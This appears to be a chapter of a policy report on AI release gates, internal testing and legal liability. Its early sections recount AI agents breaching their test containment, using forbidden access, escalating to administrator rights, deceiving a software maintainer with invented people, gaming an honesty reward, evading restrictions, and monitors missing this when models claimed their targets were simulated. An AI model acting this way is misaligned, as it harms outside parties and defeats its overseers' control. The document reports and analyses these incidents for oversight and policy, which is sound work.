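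OpenAI had been getting warnings for weeks. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Early in July, after the agents had caused an outage, engineers made repairs and resumed work. Two days later, the agents found a new way to communicate, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had misjudged how serious the fault was, and then it relied on a repair that failed.

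OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for success) on the latest models it meant to deploy. It restarted the largest of the paused runs on 28 August.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude got into real organisations' systems. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left the connection open. In one case Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had been able to contact by that date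 hadn't noticed anything.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It also changed its view of the cause. It had first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated. Its researchers then replayed the case involving Claude Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reasoning towards the conclusion that let it continue, and admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

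In the third set of incidents, a government body ran the tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, in which Mythos 5 invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

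Anthropic first responded to that incident by calling for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It also paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models until the testers agreed to new rules.

(AISI is outside both companies, so by giving it these models they had strictly speaking made a very small release. Neither camp in the older dispute had that kind of release in mind.)

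### When the test is the hazard

These events complicate the case for a release gate because the agents did their damage during the kind of testing a gate requires. Testers switch off the safeguards that customers get so they can measure the most a model can do, and in this respect the models they used in July were less safe than the ones customers had. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Anthropic believes the filters on its public models would have blocked its three main incidents.

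A supporter of gates can fairly reply that a few break-ins during testing are much better than millions of people getting an unsafe model, but testing can no longer be counted as harmless. More thorough testing means more runs by stronger models with fewer safeguards, and each of those runs needs working containment.

Acceleration ethics is harder to defend in the case of the research model. Brusseau wants those who would stop a system to make the case against it, but nobody outside OpenAI could object to a model they didn't know existed, and it had no users to find its faults. His comparison between AI and a painting also fails here, even as a defence of the freedom to build. A painting in a locked studio affects nobody outside it, but building this model was enough to hurt the people at Hugging Face.

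### Keep the model inside, or stop training it?

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that by November many employees no longer thought the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some people inside and outside the companies want to keep such models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common either opinion is among the thousands of people who work at the two companies.

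An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's reply is right about dangers that come from the model itself. Between 13 and 19 July, the OpenAI agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A model used internally runs close to the machines its developer uses to train the next one, and staff may give it wider permissions than any customer would. Cancelling a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't by itself stop the company from running the model.

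Keeping a model internal removes the danger that outsiders will misuse it, provided nobody steals the weights. That may be most of the danger from a model whose main risk is helping someone build a biological weapon. Withholding release does much less to reduce the danger from a model that attacks other people's computers unprompted. So the two groups of employees may disagree partly because they are worried about different risks.

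Stopping training would deal with both dangers in any model not yet built. It would also give up whatever good those models might do, and a company that stops alone may fall behind a less careful rival. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, says that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, as soon as possible.

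### Moving the gate earlier

One possible lesson is that requirements at release come too late, and that a developer should have to meet some condition before it uses a model internally, or even before it trains one.

Before training a model, a developer can inspect the conditions it will train under, even though it can't yet test the model itself. Anthropic did this in April 2026, before it knew of any break-in. It had been producing training exercises faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded cheating or couldn't be solved honestly. It froze changes for about a month, flagged over 10% of the exercises, and restored each flagged exercise only after repairing it. OpenAI applied a similar check in August, when it restarted a run only after new security requirements were in place.

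Anthropic also wants its outside testers to verify, before they begin, that the test machines are cut off from the internet, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. The prompt should tell the model what it may not do, not just describe the setting, because the statement "you do not have internet access" turned out to be false and Claude could reason from it.

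These conditions mostly concern the model's surroundings, which are probably the best place for an early gate. A developer can check an enclosure more reliably than a model's character, especially since Anthropic's audits missed the fault that mattered. But OpenAI had tested its enclosure too, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

### Starting continuing safety during training

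The other lesson is that monitoring and correction should begin while a model is still learning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues this from experience. The company had given some staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests hadn't covered. For example, it was told to post some results only on Slack, but it got round a restriction and posted them on a public project page. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks a whole series of actions. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published the account.

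This is iterative deployment to employees instead of the public, and it worked fairly well, but other participants in the project copied the model's method before OpenAI took the post down. The method was a harmless way of training small models faster, but a rollback could not have retrieved a dangerous one. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

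A developer can also undo training. In February Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training by returning to an earlier copy of the model, and changed the exercises.

OpenAI says it now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra-class models, the monitoring covers all tool use, including everyday internal use. Automatic alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

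On 27 June the staff on call let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, they would need evidence that it was safe to continue. OpenAI has in effect rejected Brusseau's default for its own laboratory, at least during a serious alarm.

Whether the monitors are good enough is less certain. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tried new monitors on its own incidents, the ones that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A model that loses rewards during training whenever a monitor catches it may also learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it altered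 its monitor to reduce that incentive.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. The escape is some evidence that the new containment was inadequate, but the pause suggests that the company had become more willing to stop training.

The two lessons are compatible, and both companies are acting on them. If a developer had to choose, the choice would depend on how much damage an agent can do before someone stops it. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face about two months after their first unauthorised messages, which left plenty of time for monitoring to work. A faster or more capable agent might not allow that time, and the developer would then have only the enclosure to rely on.

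### What outsiders lose

If developers keep their strongest models internal, far fewer people can look for faults in them. SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI was preparing to release it, and users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days. Outside testers and users can't examine a research model unless its developer arranges it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that the tests companies publish may not represent how they actually use their models, and that the companies can't be trusted completely to report on safety. The companies reported these incidents in considerable detail, and OpenAI gave outside investigators access. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward, and Anthropic went looking only because OpenAI had.

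Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's first disclosure that no single company "working in secret" will solve AI safety. We would expect him to say this because his business depends on open models, but his security staff caught what OpenAI had missed.

If a company keeps several generations of its models to itself and later releases only the newest, the public also gets no experience with the earlier ones and faces the sudden jump that OpenAI says iterative deployment avoids.

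An unreleased model can still provide some public benefits. If a company used one to prove a theorem, it could publish a formal proof that anyone could check by computer without having the model. But if it sold medical or business advice from a hidden model, customers would have to rely on answers they couldn't check, from a system they couldn't examine.

### The research exemption

European regulators now have to decide whether harm that occurs before release falls under their authority. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission itself says only that it has asked the companies for information and is assessing their replies. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human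 direction’*, it had found the documents the companies first volunteered insufficient, and its questions cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from a test. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company had put into service. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the law in the testing phase, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both arguments. People familiar with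 the Commission's plans have suggested that it could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

Apollo Research argues that the Act covers internal use unless a developer built and uses the system solely for scientific research, though it calls this an open question. Even under that reading, OpenAI's July test would be a difficult case, because the model was for research only but the company runs such tests partly to decide what safeguards its products need.

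Scannell's reading seems closer to what the drafters intended, since they too expected harm to begin when a product reached the market. It would also mean that a company has fewer duties for a dangerous model it keeps than for a weaker one it sells. The official's reading avoids part of that result, but the law would apply only after a model had escaped and done some damage in Europe, so the Commission could punish a failure of containment but not require anyone to check the containment beforehand.

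## Who answers for harm when release comes first

When a company releases an AI system without first proving it safe, a fault that nobody looked for will sooner or later hurt someone, who will want to know who is responsible. Critics of releasing first say she will get no good answer. Their objection combines four claims:

1. The maker no longer has to prove that the system is safe, so the victim has to prove that it isn't.
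2. The company experiments on the public without asking.
3. Responsibility spreads over the developer, the firm that deploys the system and the user until nobody bears it.
4. Nobody fixed a standard beforehand, so the company can always reply that it is still improving the system.

People usually argue both that a company should get users' consent and that it should compensate anyone it injures, but a company could do either without the other.

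### Who has to prove what

Brusseau wants the people who would stop a release to justify stopping it, whereas the law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) want developers of high-risk AI to justify releasing it. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, they propose that such a system should be unlawful until its developer has shown a public authority that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. The developer would have to explain why the system is legitimate as well as how it works, and the public could read at least a summary. They call this ex ante (advance) justification. It would apply to roughly the systems that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing.

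A licence can also allow one use of a system and forbid another. Researchers found that people who searched for information about Parkinson's disease had moved the mouse with a slight tremor months earlier. Malgieri and Pasquale would let doctors use that discovery to offer an early diagnosis, but would probably refuse a licence to a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the tremor.

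Critics of releasing first argue that penalties come too late and are often so small that companies treat them as a cost of doing business. They also cite Italy, where the data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika and then ChatGPT in early 2023. They think the authority was right, but say that many users suffered emotional distress when they lost the services. By then, regulators could hurt people either by leaving a product in use or by removing it. Checking a product before release avoids this problem because users haven't yet grown attached to it.

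Their plan for introducing licences gives up some of this advantage. To make the scheme manageable, they suggest starting with the largest companies, and perhaps requiring proof of fairness and accuracy once a system affects more than a million people. A system with a million users is well past release, so licensing it would mean reviewing a product people may already depend on. They recognise that a small company can make a very dangerous system, and would extend the requirement faster where the risks call for it.

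The first claim in the objection also confuses the burden of proof for releasing a system with the burden of proof for compensating somebody it has hurt. A licence shifts only the first. A patient injured by an approved medicine may still have to prove in court that the medicine caused the injury, so Malgieri and Pasquale mean licences to complement lawsuits. Lawmakers could also shift only the second, by letting a company release what it likes but making it prove its innocence when somebody is hurt.

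Releasing first often puts the burden of proof on the victim, though it doesn't have to. The company holds the test results, the records of use and any emails in which its staff objected. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that customers of AI products that give legal help need technical experts and expensive access to the company's documents to prove fault and causation, and may already have signed a contract that limits what the company owes.

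### Experiments on the public

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, made the complaint about consent in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He imagined a drug company announcing that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to handle the dangers of its new medicine. Nobody would accept that, he wrote, so technology companies should also have to test their products on informed volunteers first.

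Mizrahi goes too far in calling iterative deployment "utterly empty" as a safety measure, since OpenAI found and reversed the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A trial on volunteers would also miss rare faults and leave out people who never use a product but are harmed by it, such as the women depicted in Grok's images. But volunteers in a drug trial know they are in one. When OpenAI tried out versions of GPT-4o on some of its users, those users did not know what the company's own testers feared.

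In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel sets out what a more acceptable experiment would require. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of it to judge its benefits and risks. By this definition, introducing such a technology into society is an experiment, whatever its makers call it. He agrees with the accelerationists that prediction has limits and that people can learn about some effects only through use.

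He doesn't think individual consent can make such an experiment acceptable. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology will affect. Even if somebody could, each of those people would have a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. And a person can't give informed consent to risks nobody knows about yet. So he turns to the principles behind medical consent, which are avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. He derives 16 conditions from these principles and from codes for research on human subjects. The table applies the conditions to the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

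| Condition | How the update did |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn the risks | Failed: a test for flattery existed, and OpenAI didn't run one |
| Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly met: OpenAI searched for fraud but not yet for distress |
| Ability and willingness to stop | Met for the update, but the restored version also flattered people |
| Containing risks as far as reasonable | Weak: the testers' doubts didn't delay the launch |
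| Deliberate, gradual growth | Weak: a trial on some users, then everyone within two days |
| Flexibility, without lock-in | Mostly met: OpenAI had an older version ready |
| No damage to society's resilience | Unclear: some users may have come to rely on it instead of on people |
| Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Met |
| Clear division of responsibilities | Weak outside the company |
| Informed subjects | Weak: OpenAI announced a better personality, not the testers' doubts |
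| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Absent |
| Subjects' influence over the experiment | Partly met: complaints worked, but users' ratings had helped cause the fault |
| Freedom to withdraw | Met on paper, but hard for a dependent user |
| Protection of vulnerable people | Weak |
| Fair sharing of risks and benefits | Doubtful: a few people suffered most of the harm |
| Reversible harm, or else compensation | Nobody can reverse a death, and compensation may require a lawsuit |

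OpenAI does fairly well on the conditions about correcting mistakes and badly on those about who had a say. But van de Poel warns against treating the conditions as a checklist. Each is a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, and he expects people to revise the list as they gain experience. Demanding a parliamentary vote on a small change to a chatbot's tone would be absurd, but a legislature might satisfy the condition about democratic approval by passing a general law on what companies may try out on the public, and under what safeguards.

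The condition that there be no other way to learn the same thing is harder for OpenAI to avoid, and applying it requires no new institution. If a company can find a fault by running a test in its own laboratory, it has no good reason to find it by experimenting on users.

Freedom to withdraw also depends on who chose the product. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work. Employers often choose the AI used there, so an employee who wants to withdraw from the experiment may have to quit.

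### Many hands

In December 2025 Amazon asked its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a fault in a service that shows customers their spending. The agent deleted the running system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, report that Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but had never extended that rule to AI agents.

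In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a large organisation's harm that none of them seems responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish later used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person near an automated system who takes the blame for its failure, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Blaming Amazon's engineer fits her description because somebody else had decided that an agent could use the engineer's access without asking, although the engineer probably did have more access than was wise.

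Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it told him he could claim the discount after his trip. He bought a ticket, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy didn't allow late claims. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$812.

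*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that responsibility need not disappear when several parties share it. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot it had put in front of the customer, and left the airline to settle any complaint against its suppliers. Where the law makes one party answer to the victim, it is mainly the companies that must sort out blame along a long supply chain.

Medsker and Virmani point out that the facts favoured Moffatt. His loss was definite, one message had caused it, and a suitable tribunal was available. He also had a screenshot. If a company's data vanishes after AI agents from several suppliers have worked on it, the company may not know which agent was at fault. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit wiped a customer's database against instructions, then falsely told him that he couldn't restore the data. A victim in that position needs records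 that the agent can't rewrite.

### When "still improving" becomes an excuse

A company that promises to keep correcting its system can answer any complaint by pointing to the next version. Without a limit on how often the system may fail, nobody can say when the company has broken its promise. This problem arose when OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra differently, because it had published no limit that could explain the difference.

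Courts don't need a published limit, however. Under the usual rule of negligence, a court decides after an accident how much care a sensible person would have taken. In 1928, two American tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners responsible in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could find that an AI company should have tested for flattery in 2025 even if most of its rivals didn't.

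In US federal courts, a victim generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent before it. Lawmakers wanted to avoid discouraging repairs, and that aim makes sense for AI too. But the rule gives the company no defence for harm done before the repair, and neither does a promise to improve.

When the standard is set only after an accident, engineers have to guess beforehand what it will be. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that a company may spend too much on precautions to protect itself from courts that might misjudge how careful it was. A published limit would help careful developers as well as victims.

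### When paying afterwards is stricter than a permit

Defenders of early release can reply that a permit lets a company off lightly, because the company satisfies the regulator once and can then say, if the product hurts somebody, that it did everything the government asked. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that passed the government's full approval process before sale. But the next year, the court let a woman who had lost her arm sue the maker of an approved drug, because Congress had written different rules for drugs. Whether a permit weakens the right to sue therefore depends on lawmakers and courts.

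Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has explained how the duty to pay can make a company careful. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident after that spending, and *h* the harm. Society wants the lowest possible total of

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under *strict liability*, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It then bears exactly this total, so it keeps the total down out of self-interest.

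Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm if the developer tests it for a week, and a 2% chance if it tests for three months. The longer test costs an extra $5 million but reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $2 million. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will run the longer test, because it saves an expected $3 million overall, and no regulator has to know how long the test should be.

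The incentive fails if the developer has only $50 million. It can't lose more than it has, so the longer test costs $5 million but saves it only $4 million in expected damages. The same happens to a rich developer if only half the victims sue. In that case Shavell would let courts double the damages, so that the developer again expects to pay for the whole harm.

Negligence is also weaker than strict liability because a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for accidents that happen anyway. Suppose that, even with reasonable care, a product has a 2% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and that releasing it is worth $1 million to society after testing costs but before counting that harm. The harm would cost $2 million on average, so the product should stay off the market. A developer liable only for negligence could still profit from releasing it, while one under strict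 liability would have to include that $2 million in its costs.

Strict liability is a serious alternative to a release gate, and it answers part of the objection. It lets a developer release a system on its own judgment but makes it pay for the harm if that judgment is wrong, even if nobody could have known better. An accelerationist who is confident that problems can be fixed after release ought to find those terms acceptable.

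### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after harm occurs and rules beforehand. Lawsuits work better when companies know more than the government about the risk, because a badly informed regulator will demand the wrong precautions. Rules work better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might do, or when victims are unlikely to sue. The last consideration is administrative cost. A regulator has to check every company, while courts act only when something goes wrong. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

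AI products differ a good deal on all four.

| Product and harm | Who knows more about the risk? | Can the injurer pay? | Will victims sue? | Cost of a case | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline chatbot misquotes a fare | The airline | Yes | Sometimes | Low in a small-claims tribunal | Lawsuits |
| General chatbot worsens a mental illness | The developer, which holds the conversations | A large developer can | Some families do after a death; few people do for milder harm | High, because the cause is disputed | Both |
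| Hiring system rejects people unfairly | The developer and the employer | Usually | Seldom, because applicants don't know why they failed | High | Rules |
| Open image model makes fake pornography | Both sides know the main risk | The abuser often can't | Seldom, because the abuser may be anonymous | High | Rules |
| Future system helps to start a pandemic | Perhaps nobody | No | Too late to matter | Almost beside the point | Rules |

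The case for lawsuits is good in the first row and gets weaker further down. Of these considerations, knowledge most favours releasing first, since developers usually understand their systems better than officials do, but they may not understand them well enough. If nobody can foresee a fault, the threat of paying for it doesn't help a developer choose which tests to run, though it can still lead the developer to release more slowly or set money aside.

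Holding developers liable after release depends on victims suing, which is perhaps the approach's weakest point for AI. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) sets out the argument that many of generative AI's harms go unnoticed or are hard to measure, which makes them more like damage to public health than like a road accident. For example, a person who got slightly worse advice from a biased chatbot for a year has no single injury to take to court.

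Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause raise a different problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* says AI legal services often come from young companies with little money, which have no financial reason to worry about damages larger than their assets. One remedy is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that it must be compulsory because a company that could never pay a large claim gains little by insuring against it. Evidence from pollution law suggests that such requirements can help. For the most powerful AI, however, insurers would have few past disasters to base prices on.

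*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that lawsuits are reasonably well suited to many harms from AI products but are a weak way to govern the development of the most advanced models. Proposals for those models would make developers liable for the harm customers cause other people by misusing them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns against relying only on prevention, because some harms appear only in use. Both points are sound, and they concern different risks.

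*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulation falls short because regulators know too little, and liability falls short because companies escape paying some of the damages.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he first used the chatbot for homework and came to confide in it, and that it eventually helped him plan his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the complaint's claim that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of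 his mentions of suicide.

The parents also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch in May 2024, just before a Google announcement. This allegation bears most directly on the practice of releasing first. To prove it, the parents would have to show that OpenAI cut the testing short, which depends largely on its internal records, and that the missing tests would have made a difference. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so tests of long conversations would have been relevant. The records might show whether the original schedule included any.

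OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In November 2025 it told the court that Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also cited its terms, which forbid users to ask for advice on suicide and warn them against relying on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", PC Gamer reports. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to make its case respectfully and with attention to the facts.

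ChatGPT may have often recommended help and also given dangerous answers, so the two sides' figures don't contradict each other. The argument from the terms of use is less convincing. A company can foresee that some teenagers will talk about suicide to a product that invites them to talk about anything, and a company that monitors for such messages has evidently foreseen it. The argument also fits the critics' claim about responsibility quite closely, since it puts part of the blame on the user. But a company can raise a defence and still lose, and a lawsuit can make both sides produce evidence.

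This kind of accountability is slow and begins only after somebody has died. The Raines also found their son's conversations on his phone, evidence that many victims lack. If a chatbot harms someone who deletes the conversations, the family may never suspect the chatbot.

### The states' lawsuits

State governments can sue when individual victims don't. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) of 1 June against OpenAI and Sam Altman opens by rejecting a claim the company had made to parents. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text.

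Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise the states' allegations against OpenAI in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The main one is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

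Making deception the main charge partly solves the problem of the missing standard, because a company that calls its product safe has in effect set a standard for itself. The states can compare what OpenAI said with what it knew and did, without having to persuade a judge how often a chatbot may fail. For example, they say OpenAI broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

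A company can also protect itself against this kind of suit by promising less, so the threat of being sued may lead to vaguer announcements rather than safer products. These suits are therefore a poor substitute for a limit that someone outside the company sets.

The lawsuits also cover more than released products. All eight cite the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If Iowa's claim succeeds, a state court would hold a company responsible for harm from a test, the kind of activity that the EU's AI Act may exempt.

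Nine state courts, including the one hearing Florida's case, will consider many of the same questions and may answer them differently. Private plaintiffs also filed five suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026). An approval process would probably have been cheaper than all these cases, but it would also have applied to the many products that never lead to a lawsuit.

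### Software under Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has extended its rules on defective products to software that keeps changing. The new Product Liability Directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. The new directive treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A person hurt by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

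Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when it put the product into circulation. That made sense for products like kettles, which don't change after they are sold, but an update can make a harmless chatbot dangerous. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, including an update, that is still within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

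Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January 2027, and an update in April makes it give parents the wrong doses of a medicine. The developer can't defend itself by saying that the January version was correct. That defence would also fail if the January version had become dangerous because medical advice changed and the developer never issued a necessary correction. The directive makes a company pay for some of the harm caused by missing updates, although it doesn't itself require anyone to issue them. A manufacturer isn't liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner didn't install it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers will rarely have that excuse.

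The directive is harder to apply to open weights. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that publishes weights as part of its business may be covered, but once it has published a corrected version, it could probably argue that people with the old copies were responsible for installing the new one.

Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country removes it. Here too, the relevant period lasts as long as the product stays within the manufacturer's control, so ignorance at release stops being an excuse once somebody could have found the fault. This is a sensible answer to Brusseau's point that some harms come to light only through use, because it gives developers a reason to keep looking. Under the directive, a product also isn't defective merely because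 a better version came out later, so improving a system doesn't count as admitting a fault.

The burden of proof partly shifts to the manufacturer. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume the product defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the link or both if she shows they are likely. Contract terms can't exclude this liability, but a court may reduce the damages if the victim was partly at fault.

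The directive has large gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Jake Moffatt. It also doesn't count information as a product, which may weaken a claim in the case of the wrong dose. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said a few minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. AI companies may argue that courts should treat a chatbot's bad advice the same way. The comparison is imperfect, since software produces the advice and an engineer can correct the software, but courts haven't settled the question.

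A second law would have filled some of the gaps. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases where victims must prove fault. It would have made companies disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and let courts presume in some circumstances that a company's fault had led to what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. If an AI system unfairly rejects a woman's loan application, she must therefore rely on ordinary national law and on rules against discrimination. To use either, she first has to find out that the system treated her differently from other people, and the bank has little reason to tell her.

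## Rules that combine approval before release with duties after it

A woman whose bank turns her down because of a faulty AI system would be better off if someone had checked the system before the bank used it and were still checking it now. Most rules for risky products require both checks. They differ in how strict the first check is, who does it, and what the maker must do afterwards.

| Rules | Before release | After release | Who decides on release | What can follow a failure |
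|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Trials that show safety and benefit | Reports of side effects, and new studies on request | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Warnings or withdrawal |
| US medical devices | For most AI devices, proof of similarity to a device already on sale | Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions | The FDA | Correction or recall |
| EU, high-risk AI (from December 2027) | A check against the law's requirements | Monitoring plan and incident reports | Usually the developer | Correction, withdrawal or fines |
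| EU, most powerful general models | Tests and risk assessment, but no permit | Incident reports and continued risk reduction | The developer | Restriction, recall or fines |
| China, public generative AI | Security assessment and registration | Removal of illegal content, retraining and reports | The internet regulator | Suspension |
| California | A safety policy and a report on each new model | Incident reports, normally within 15 days | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million |
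| New York (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Incident reports within 72 hours | The developer | Fines of up to $3 million |
| US federal framework | Early access for the government, officially voluntary | Not public | The company, under government pressure | Unclear |
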